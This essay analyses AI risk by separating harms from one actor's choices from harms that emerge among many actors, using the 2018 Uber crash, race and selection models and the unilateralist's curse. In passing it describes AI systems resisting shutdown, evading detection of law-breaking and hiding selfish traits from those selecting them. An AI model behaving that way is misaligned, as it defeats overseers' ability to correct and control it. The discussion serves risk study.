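# Risks from actors' choices and risks from system dynamics in long-term planning for advanced AI

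## What separates the two kinds of risk

Risks from advanced artificial intelligence differ in how much they depend on any one actor. Actor-choice risks would fall greatly if a single identifiable person, organisation, state or AI system chose differently, for example if a terrorist decided against using a model to design a pathogen, or a government decided against an AI surveillance system that would keep it in power permanently. Emergent risks arise from the interaction of many actors and stay about the same if any one of them changes. The usual example is a race in which each developer gains by moving faster and taking less care. If one company leaves the race, the main effect may be that its customers move to the companies that stay.

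Neither label is standard. Writers use "misuse" or "agential risk" for something close to actor-choice risk and "structural" or "systemic" risk for emergent risk, but they draw the boundaries differently.

Planners need to distinguish the two kinds of risk because they call for different remedies. Policing, access controls and better training of a particular AI model address particular actors, while treaties, liability law and industry-wide standards address the conditions that all actors face. Plans that look decades ahead also give special weight to irreversible harms. The gravest is existential catastrophe, which *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) defines as human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Lock-in is a wider term for any situation, good or bad, that has become very hard to reverse. It can result from power concentration,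 the gathering of decisive economic, political or military power in few hands. After an ordinary disaster, a society can look for the cause and change its rules. It can't do this after extinction, and may be able to only with great difficulty after lock-in, so planners have to work out beforehand which changes would lower the risk.

### The counterfactual test

By 2019, most discussions sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse is harm from someone using AI for a harmful purpose, such as spreading faked video to disrupt an election. An accident is harm from an AI system behaving in a way its makers did not intend. The main case in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 catalogue of technical problems, is a system with the wrong objective.

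Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that the categories of misuse and accident focus attention on the last step in a causal chain, where a person misused the technology or a system misbehaved. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, bans on obviously dangerous tools and punishment for culpable individuals. Both categories also imply that a change involving one agent, such as denying a criminal access or making an engineer more patient, would have made the harm much less likely. They argued that in many situations the level of risk would be about the same after any such change. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

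A counterfactual test separates actor-choice risks from emergent risks. Let $p$ be the probability of some harm as things stand, $p_i$ its probability if actor $i$ alone behaves differently, and $p_S$ its probability if the situation of all the actors changes, for example through a new law or technology. If $p - p_i$ is large for some actor, the harm is an actor-choice risk. If $p - p_i$ is small for every actor but $p - p_S$ is large, it is an emergent risk. The value of $p_i$ has to include how everyone else responds. If a company abandons a dangerous product and a rival launches the same thing a month later, $p_i$ is close to $p$.

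*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) recounts how people repurposed a drug-discovery AI system, which generated thousands of candidate chemical weapons in under six hours. If one chemist repeated the exercise, intending to make and release the result, that would be a simple case of actor-choice risk. Should the police arrest the chemist, or the chemist have a change of heart, the danger from this plan would be gone, even though every law, market and laboratory stayed as it was. This is true only if there are few such chemists. If thousands were waiting, stopping one would achieve little, and the risk would no longer depend on one actor's choice. The harm would still be misuse, so misuse and actor-choice risk are not quite the same.

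*AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues, 2019) illustrates emergent risk with a hypothetical AI platform that forecasts harvests. The platform predicts that in five years maize yields will drop by 20% in a region that grows a tenth of the world's supply. Growers hoard, prices jump, and people far away go hungry. The model has worked as intended, and nobody has used it maliciously. One grower who kept selling would barely change the price, but rules on hoarding or on releasing forecasts could change the outcome for everyone.

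However, the test can give different results for the same chain of events, depending on how easily others can replace the actor. The company that runs the platform is also an actor, and Schim van der Loeff and colleagues want it to share its forecasts only with appropriate parties and under set conditions. Its choice to withhold a forecast matters a great deal if nobody else can make one, but very little if five competitors sell similar forecasts.

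A structural cause is a feature of the situation, such as an incentive or a technology, that pushes even careful and well-meaning actors towards harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe consider both how AI can create such causes and how existing ones can shape AI. Nuclear deterrence, for example, rests on each side's ability to strike back after an attack, and better data processing might let a state find missiles and submarines that were once safely hidden. A purely defensive government could then feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, and a nuclear war might follow without any AI system taking part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to the railway timetables of 1914, but acknowledge that it remains to be seen how plausible the scenario is. Existing structures can also shape AI, as when a military adopts autonomous weapons that it knows to be accident-prone because it expects its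 adversaries to adopt them.

### When the actor is an AI system

The actor in this test does not have to be human. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers or users did not want it to have, can play the same causal role as the chemist. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a misaligned system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, whereas in an accident neither the humans nor the AI realise what the consequences will be. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists the AI as the adversary in cases of misalignment.

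The best-known illustration of risk from an actor's choices is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In Kasirzadeh's retelling, the system might eliminate humans to keep them from switching it off, and might also turn their bodies into paperclips. If that one system had a different goal, the catastrophe would not happen. This conclusion assumes only that the system's behaviour depends on its goals and that different goals would mean less danger, so it requires no view about machine consciousness.

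Looking at why a developer made a choice may change how the risk is classified. If a developer released a system untested because three rivals were about to release theirs, correcting that system won't prevent the next untested release. Risks can also arise in a multi-agent system, in which several AI agents act in the same environment and affect one another. For example, automated trading programs can turn a small error into a chain of sales even though each program follows its instructions. It may then be impossible to find one program whose correction would have made the market safe.

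### The Uber crash of 2018

Hypothetical cases are easy to sort because their inventors choose the causes. Real cases are harder, and writers on structural risk have discussed one several times. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at 45 miles per hour under computer control. Its software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and kept tracking her, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation was beyond what its braking system could handle.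 Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking merely to soften an impact, and relied on the human operator for that. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the crash, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash an accident in the technical sense. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, writing nine months before the NTSB finished its report, blamed incentives instead. On their account, the car had detected Herzberg in time, but engineers had deliberately turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

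The NTSB's findings give the technical reading more support than Zwetsloot and Dafoe allowed. The software detected an object but failed to recognise it as a pedestrian. Uber told the investigators that its newer software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). That is a company's claim about its own product, but if it is right, better engineering alone would have saved her.

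The motive is in doubt as well. Uber officials gave a different explanation, according to the transport news site Streetsblog. They said Volvo had designed its automatic braking for a human driver, and Uber could not at the time build its own system on top of it. Uber could also have feared looking bad, but if incompatibility was the main reason, competition explains less of the crash than Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest. Whatever the motive, the NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of safety by switching off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them.

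A third reading takes the decision itself as the cause. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) described the crash as partly an accident, because the engineers showed some incompetence, and partly a result of structural causes. They mistakenly wrote that a passenger had died. A reader of their post objected to the word "accident", arguing that the engineers almost certainly knew that disabling a brake would make the car less safe. In the reader's view, they had chosen appearances over safety, perhaps telling themselves that their jobs left them no choice. Clarke largely agreed, and replied that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture.

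The test gives several answers for the Tempe crash. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A different choice by one person that evening would therefore probably have been enough. But the NTSB also called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to pay less attention when they supervise a machine that usually works. Replacing her with another operator for a year of night shifts might reduce the risk over the whole year much less than it would have reduced the risk on 18 March.

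Uber had choices too. Less than five months before the crash, it cut the operators in each car from two to one, while Cruise, the self-driving affiliate of General Motors, used two. Both companies were competing to build the same product, so competition cannot have forced the cut. Fortune reported that Uber's unit also had no standalone safety division and no formal safety plan. This is fairly good evidence that a different company in Uber's position would have run a safer programme, though Cruise may have had more patient owners, and one comparison can't show how much of the difference came from free choice.

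Only one of the six recommendations in the NTSB's summary went to Uber. Two went to the federal road-safety regulator, two to the state of Arizona, and one to the association of state vehicle administrators. If these bodies acted on the recommendations, developers would have to submit safety self-assessments to the regulator, and Arizona would have experts examine each application before allowing tests on its roads. These rules would apply to careless and careful companies alike. The list shows where investigators saw room for improvement, but it does not measure how many lives each change would save.

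Whether Uber counts as an actor or as part of the structure depends on who is looking. A regulator sees one company among several, while an engineer inside it sees the chief executive's plans and the missing safety division as working conditions that one employee can hardly change. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from safety science to AI, uses the word "hazard" for a condition in a system that can lead to harm but has not yet done so. The missing safety plan was a hazard in this sense well before March 2018.

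*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies this idea to AI companies. It argues that an organisation may complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, without negligence or malice, because the drift operates through those same processes. As evidence, it identifies a pattern common to three earlier technological disasters and argues that the same pattern is already present in AI development. This is a reason to look inside companies, but it doesn't show that they are drifting. If the argument is correct, saying that a company should have chosen differently is often too imprecise to explain what would have had to change.

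### Structure as a way of looking

Clarke and Whittlestone conclude from mixed cases like this one that structure is mainly a perspective on risk. One can look for the incentives behind any risk, including those that everybody calls accidents or misuse. So it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, or how much to spend on structural risk as such. They propose asking instead how important structural causes are for a given risk, or how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures.

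When a harm needs several causes together, removing any one of them removes much of the risk, so the total can't be divided into a separate share for each cause. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening and requires both a careless developer and market pressure against delay. Making the developer careful would cut the chance to 2%, while relieving the market pressure would cut it to 3%. By this measure, the developer's choice accounts for 80% of the risk and the market for 70%. These figures add up to 150% because the two reductions overlap.

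Clarke and Whittlestone still find it useful to speak of AI risks with structural causes, such as the release of a half-tested model under competitive pressure, and of "non-AI" risks that AI partly causes, such as the nuclear example. In some of their cases, competent firms and states with no malicious intent gradually hand control to AI systems because those that refuse fall behind economically or militarily. Incentives explain almost everything in these cases, so the structural perspective applies to some risks much more than others, even though there is no sharp boundary between them.

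Krueger (2023) objects to the older division for a different reason in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). He argues that both words misdescribe how an AI catastrophe would probably happen. "Accident" suggests that nobody could have seen it coming and excuses people who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests that someone wanted the result, though hardly anyone wants to destroy the world. He expects reckless deployment by people who are somewhat selfish and will accept a small chance of catastrophe in return for a large personal gain.

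Several researchers defended the word "accident" in the comments on Krueger's post. John Wentworth associated it with industrial accidents, which he understood as coming from painfully obvious risks that nobody had mitigated. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds to him as if no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger granted that this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep a way to distinguish catastrophes that an AI's builders intended from those they did not, since newcomers tend to assume that any talk of extinction by AI is about the intended kind.

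Much of this dispute is about connotation, and Krueger later clarified that he objected more to using the two words as a dichotomy than to the words themselves. Even Byrnes agreed with him on that point. Byrnes's example is a war in which each side's AI does what its generals want and the crossfire kills everyone. Neither AI has malfunctioned, and it would be strange to say that either army had misused its weapons. Krueger's other claim, that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, is harder to accept as it stands. He recommends Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a primer, but they argue that this kind of share may be meaningless. His claim makes more sense as a forecast that changing incentives would lower the risk more than correcting any one developer would.

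Kilian offers the most detailed sorting of structural risks, into three classes:

- Antecedent structural causes, where a social condition comes before the AI hazard. A developer in a race releases a misaligned model before testing it properly, or a norm of open publication puts powerful models within reach of people who strip out their safeguards.
- Antecedent AI system causes, where the technology comes first. Kilian's examples include algorithms that select content for social media and nudge users towards more extreme material, and AI that makes it easier to design a biological weapon.
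- Deleterious feedback loops, where effects return to strengthen their causes. Companies hurry to stay ahead of one another, governments invest more out of concern for national security, and the new money makes the companies hurry more.

Kilian concedes that the classes pose a chicken-and-egg problem, since each interaction sets off others. The classes also sort risks by where a chain of causes begins, not by which change would break it. For example, an AI-designed bioweapon counts as a structural risk because AI has lowered the barrier to building one, but if only one group has the will and the means to build it, stopping that group removes most of the danger. The classes are therefore more useful for finding causes than for measuring how much each one matters. The feedback loops deserve the most attention from a planner, because they explain how $p - p_i$ can be small for every actor while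 the probability of harm stays high. Each company may believe, correctly, that slowing down alone would achieve little, and by acting on that belief it confirms the same belief in the others.

### Source and speed

A risk's source is distinct from its speed, though people often picture an actor's decision as sudden and a systemic failure as slow. Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses about existential risk help separate the two, but she pairs them in much the same way. On the decisive hypothesis, catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by one superintelligent system like the paperclip maker. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions from many AI systems wear down society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She distinguishes the hypotheses by whether the disturbance comes from one system or many, whether it spreads everywhere at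 once or through particular clusters of institutions, and whether it accelerates in one direction or builds up as separate disruptions interact.

Her example is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has polluted public debate, household devices have become tools for cyberattacks, states watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these problems is fatal by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments that no longer trust one another or their own information cannot respond together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

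So the collapse in Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario is sudden, after years of slow preparation. It also has an attacker in it. Had the attackers held back that day, the blackout would not have happened that day. But by 2040 the system is so fragile that a modest shock from elsewhere could have done the same, and over a decade the restraint of one attacker would change little. Source and speed can combine in any way:

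| | Sudden | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| **One actor's choice** | A superintelligent system with the wrong goal seizes critical infrastructure | A government extends AI surveillance year by year until nobody can remove it |
| **Interaction of many actors** | Trading programs react to one another's sales and a market crashes within minutes | Firms and states hand more and more decisions to AI systems because their rivals do |

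It is still unclear how likely the accumulative path is. Kasirzadeh addresses the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by replying that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic damage showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but societies recovered from it, so it provides little evidence that the damage would be permanent. Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that the process is too complicated to predict, and answers that this is a reason to build monitoring and simulations. That is sensible advice, but until they are built, the scenario shows only that such a path is conceivable, and its probability remains unknown.

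For planning, the distinction is a matter of degree. The useful question is which change would lower a given risk, and by how much, and an answer has to specify the actor, the period and how everyone else is likely to respond. Two people can agree on every fact about the Tempe crash and still disagree about its cause, because one is thinking of the evening of 18 March and the other of future testing on Arizona's roads. The operator's attention matters most for the risk that evening, while the number of operators, the safety plan and the state's permit rules matter more for the risk in future testing.

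## Mathematical models of races, lone actors and selection

In a mathematical model, one can change a single actor, or the conditions that all actors face, and calculate how the risk changes. Nobody can do this with a real event such as the Tempe crash, which can't be rerun with a different operator or a different permit rule. The results are only as reliable as the assumptions, so it matters where each assumption enters the model.

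### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is $c - s$, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$, whatever precautions the losers took.

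A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is its enmity towards the rival. At $e = 0$ it doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter $\mu$ sets how much capability matters compared with skipping safety precautions. When $\mu$ is large, giving up safety does little to improve a team's chance of winning.

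Suppose there are two teams and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when research groups knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Both teams start at the same $s$, so each wins half the time. Then one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$:

- Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, the probability that the two capabilities are so close that $\varepsilon$ changes the result.
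- Winning gives it $s$ on average, and losing gives it $s(1-e)$. The difference is $se$, so the extra chance of winning is worth $\varepsilon se/\mu$.
- Half the time it would have won anyway, and now its AI is more dangerous. This costs it $\varepsilon/2$.

The team keeps cutting until the gain equals the cost:

$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{2e}$$

(If $\mu$ is at least $2e$, a team never gains by cutting safety, and both teams choose complete safety.) The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. With $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, both teams choose $s = 0.5$, the chance of disaster is 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose complete safety, each would be just as likely to win, and its expected payoff would be 0.5.

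With $n$ teams, the equilibrium is $s = \mu/(en)$. A team in a crowded race is unlikely to win, so it is unlikely to be harmed by its own unsafe AI and has less reason to be careful.

How much safety a team chooses depends on what it knows about the other team's capability. If each of two teams knows only its own capability $x$, it chooses $s = x/(1+e)$, so more capable teams are more careful. If both capabilities are public, the leader's choice depends on its advantage, $\Delta$. To overtake a leader with safety $s$, the second team would have to cut its own safety to $s - \Delta$, which is then its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is $s(1-e)$. The two payoffs are equal when $s = \Delta/e$, which is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. A leader whose advantage is at least $e$ can therefore choose complete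 safety.

The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity $e$ | Range of capability $\mu$ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and so does a larger $\mu$. The effects of information and the number of teams are less simple than the paper's abstract suggests. The risk is never higher when teams know nothing about capabilities than when they have private or public knowledge, but at low enmity public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, as the third row shows. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but not if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. With $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 5$, going from two teams to five lowers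 the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks with safety and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions determine what happens if one team refuses to race, although their paper does not examine this case. In the no-information case (the first row of the table), if one team commits to complete safety and its rival doesn't notice, the risk falls only from 50% to 44%, because the less careful team now wins seven times out of eight. If the rival does notice, its best choice of safety level rises to about 0.82 and the risk drops to 12%. The committed team's expected payoff also rises, from 0.25 to 0.33.

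In a two-team race, one team's visible restraint can remove most of the risk. This is surprising because races are supposed to be the standard example of emergent risk. With five teams, one team's restraint lowers the risk only from 80% to about 75%, because the restrained team almost never wins and the other four race among themselves. Halving every team's enmity would lower the risk to 60%.

The two-team result also depends on the rival believing the commitment. A team that had promised complete safety would gain by secretly cutting corners, so an announcement alone should not convince anyone. Outside inspection would help a lot, because it turns the 44% case into the 12% case.

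All of this relies on the score $c - s$, in which every precaution reduces a team's speed. If precautions also made a system more useful, or won customers, part of the conflict would disappear. The model also has a single finish line, so no team can see a small accident, learn from it and slow down.

### Who bears the loss

Later models change the assumption about losses and reach quite different conclusions. Under standard investment theory, investors should wait when a mistake would be costly and irreversible. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), this advice fails in a race to artificial general intelligence because a catastrophe would hit every competitor alike. The size of the catastrophe then does not affect whether a company deploys or waits.

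A stripped-down calculation shows why. Let $V$ be the gain from deploying first, $D$ the loss from a catastrophe and $q$ its probability. A company that deploys expects $V - qD$. If it waits and a rival deploys an equally dangerous system, it expects $-qD$. The difference is $V$, however large $D$ is. But suppose waiting lowers the probability to $q'$. Deploying is then better by only

$$V - (q - q')D$$

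and $D$ is back in the decision. The quantity $q - q'$ is the $p - p_i$ of the counterfactual test. If $D$ is a thousand times $V$, waiting is the better choice as soon as it lowers the probability by more than a tenth of a percentage point. The cancellation is therefore fragile. It needs a company's restraint to achieve nothing at all, and "very little" is not enough.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) also concludes that universal acceleration is the only equilibrium, although joint restraint would be better for everyone. It assumes that companies and states can choose any level of investment, and that investing a little more always brings an advantage while competitors are advancing. Maximum speed follows almost immediately from that second assumption. The paper also claims that fear of loss could make the race worse, because actors see falling behind as certain and immediate but catastrophe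 as uncertain and distant. This psychological claim would no longer apply to a leader who came to see catastrophe as close.

A more recent model lets the competitors react to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines a proposal made in September 2026 by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that developers slow the growth of capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. In the model, two firms choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing at full speed). Each firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, while safety improves at its own rate. Once the more capable firm's capability exceeds the level of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows with the gap.

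Here the danger does affect the firms' behaviour. Faster progress on safety, a higher risk for a given gap and more patience about profits all favour pacing over racing. If the firms are level and only one slows down, the other keeps advancing the frontier and the risk hardly changes, so each firm's restraint has to depend on the other's. Under some conditions, racing for ever is still the only equilibrium. When the risk rises linearly with the gap, a racing equilibrium still exists even if safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can. Better safety research therefore helps in this model, but cannot by itself guarantee that the firms stop racing.

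### When the most optimistic judgement decides

The race models all depend on rivalry, but *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a danger that remains even if everyone wants the same thing. In one example, a group of scientists has accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery might help people develop defences, or it might help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference.

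In the model, $N$ agents can each take some step alone. Its true value to the world is $V^*$, which nobody knows. Each agent's estimate is $V^*$ plus a random error, and the errors are independent and no more likely to be high than low. An agent acts if its estimate is above zero. Suppose $V^*$ is negative, so that nobody should act, and each agent has a probability $p$ of wrongly thinking otherwise. Then the probability that at least one acts is

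$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

If $V^* = -1$ and the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, a single agent acts wrongly 16% of the time. The probability that at least one agent acts wrongly is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten. This happens because the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be further above the true value in larger groups, even though the average estimate becomes more accurate.

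Bostrom and colleagues adapted the idea of the unilateralist's curse from auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, as *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) also notes. Their clearest historical case is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859. He expected them to do little harm, but they destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could also have introduced rabbits.

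A simpler version of the sum is useful for comparing remedies. Suppose each actor has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others, whether through bad judgement or bad intentions:

| Actors | Chance for each | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1% | 63.4% |
| 99 | 1% | 63.0% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 39.4% |

This example puts numbers on the earlier case of the thousands of chemists. Every disaster results from somebody's decision, but removing one of the hundred actors lowers the total probability of disaster by less than half a percentage point. Halving every actor's chance of causing one lowers it by 24 points. By the counterfactual test, this is an emergent risk, although the actors never compete and need not know of one another.

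To tell which kind of risk they face, planners have to know how the risk is spread among the actors as well as the total. Suppose one actor has a 50% chance of causing a disaster and the other ninety-nine have about 0.3% each. The total is again 63.4%, but removing the dangerous actor lowers it to 27%.

The total depends on the assumption that the actors go wrong independently. If all hundred relied on the same evidence and would go wrong together or not at all, the total would be 1%. Real actors fall between these two cases, since they read the same papers and copy one another's methods. But shared evidence can also mislead everyone at once, and then each actor's chance of going wrong is higher to begin with.

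Bostrom and colleagues propose that an agent in this position should become less willing to act alone. The group could share its reasoning, hold a vote or defer to an existing institution. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference the next year could agree on guidelines.

Agents who cannot communicate can still require a higher estimate of a step's value before they take it. In one worked case, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. With a threshold of 1, four agents would take a step worth $-1$ only 9% of the time, down from 50%, and would still take a step worth $+1$ 94% of the time. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to treating the curse as a flaw in collective action as such, because agents who know their own fallibility act more cautiously. Bostrom and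 colleagues agree that sufficiently rational agents can manage the curse, but doubt that many people can do the calculation, which requires at least a guess at how many others could act.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises a harder objection, using evidence from Bostrom and colleagues themselves. They admit that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries would have stopped them. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, presumably against the judgement of most colleagues with the same access. They answer that successes may simply be more memorable than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse corrected the balance. Both answers are possible, but they have little evidence behind them. A better reply, for existential catastrophe, is that the historical record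 contains only mistakes that humanity survived, so it cannot show that the next one will be survivable. This supports special caution about irreversible steps, but hardly a general rule of conformity.

The unilateralist's curse can also work in reverse, producing too much caution. When a plan needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic judgement decides whether it goes ahead, as with a veto in the UN Security Council. A treaty that any one state can block carries the same risk.

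The two models have different implications for openness because they concern different kinds of information. The unilateralist's curse weakens when people pool evidence about whether a step is harmful, but a race can become more dangerous when teams learn how close their rivals are. Developers could in principle publish what they know about dangers and keep their progress secret, although evidence of a new danger will often reveal a new capability.

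### How a careless strategy spreads

Carelessness can spread simply because developers tend to copy whatever has succeeded, even if nobody calculates an equilibrium. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game in which two companies choose each round between a safe step, which costs money and moves them forward by 1, and an unsafe step, which moves them forward by 1.5 and adds to the risk of a setback. The companies don't know how many rounds the race will last. The leader takes a prize, and only the leader can suffer the setback.

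*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives average payoffs for a game of this type. Let $r$ be the chance that a company which is always unsafe loses everything:

| | Against an always-safe company | Against an always-unsafe company |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always unsafe** | $121.6(1-r)$ | $68(1-r)$ |

Now take a large population of developers who meet at random, and let $y$ be the share who are always unsafe. The average payoffs are

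$$f_{\text{safe}} = 59(1-y) + 5.4y, \qquad f_{\text{unsafe}} = (1-r)\,[121.6(1-y) + 68y]$$

The replicator rule, which biologists and economists use to model selection, makes a strategy's share grow in proportion to its payoff relative to the average:

$$y_{\text{next}} = y \times \frac{f_{\text{unsafe}}}{(1-y)f_{\text{safe}} + y f_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

With $r = 0.3$ and 1% of developers unsafe at the start, the unsafe share is 6% after five rounds of copying, 38% after ten and more than 99% after fifteen. The average payoff falls from 59 to 48. Every developer ends up worse off than if all had stayed safe, but none would have gained at any point by switching back to safe development. Persuading the first unsafe developer to switch back would only delay this outcome until another developer tried unsafe development.

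With $r = 0.7$, the same 1% dies out, because unsafe developers now do better only if they already make up more than 60% of the population. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that only the all-unsafe outcome is stable when $r$ is below 0.515, only the all-safe outcome is stable when $r$ is above 0.921, and both are stable in between. A liability law that raised a careless company's expected losses could therefore change the direction of selection, as could the decisions of a few developers when the unsafe share is near 60%.

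Although the companies in this game bear the setback themselves, carelessness still takes over whenever the risk is below about one half. If most of the harm fell on outsiders, $r$ would be even lower.

### Selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applies selection to the AI systems themselves. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet these conditions because companies tailor them to different tasks, new versions build on old ones, and users adopt some far more than others.

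To illustrate which traits would spread, Hendrycks compares an AI agent under the rule "don't break the law" with one under the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and competitors will copy it. Similarly, an agent that is hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off. He calls such traits selfish because they help a system spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. Careful developers don't solve the problem, since their systems lose ground to those of less scrupulous developers. AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, a catalogue of arguments about existential risk, includes the same general mechanism, in which competition can select outcomes that all the parties dislike.

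Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety, citing the move from hand-written programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules people could inspect, to neural networks that their makers understand poorly. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that they will accept systems that work against them, which a buyer has much more reason to refuse.

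In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich base their objection on the difference between blind selection and selection by people. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions, but dog breeding does too, and breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by deciding which ones reproduce. Selfishness tends to evolve when selection is blind. Boudry and Friederich considered AI a domesticated species because people still decided which systems to develop, release and discard. They add that domesticated does not mean safe, because some armies will want lethal machines, just as some breeders want fighting dogs.

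Hendrycks anticipated part of this in his appendix, where he argues that competition dictates what the breeders select. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power both became safer over decades of competition. Passengers avoid airlines that crash, regulators set standards, and serious failures are expensive. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988, for example, exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. In the terms of the race game, such an industry has a high $r$.

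These examples show that competition doesn't always make technology more dangerous. They are less reassuring about AI, because passengers can see a crash and punish the airline afterwards. After an existential catastrophe, no customers would be left to punish the developer, and a developer may expect to bear only a tiny part of the loss. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI also has a far wider range of uses than a reactor and more obscure inner workings, but they don't think either difference would favour selfishness in particular.

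Deception is the most difficult point, because a system that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfish traits and survive. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain, and that the trait would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because if training produced a little selfishness by accident, selection would only have to preserve and strengthen it. The second points to a gap in Hendrycks's case, since he gives no estimate of how often designers would miss the signs.

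The two sides agree about what would happen if AI systems began to copy themselves and compete for resources without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich call this going feral and consider it a grave danger. Their reassurance therefore holds only while people control the copying. It also doesn't address the argument that AI systems could come to behave the same way for another reason, which is that a system with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and gain power. Boudry later wrote in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that this argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

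### Conditions and probabilities

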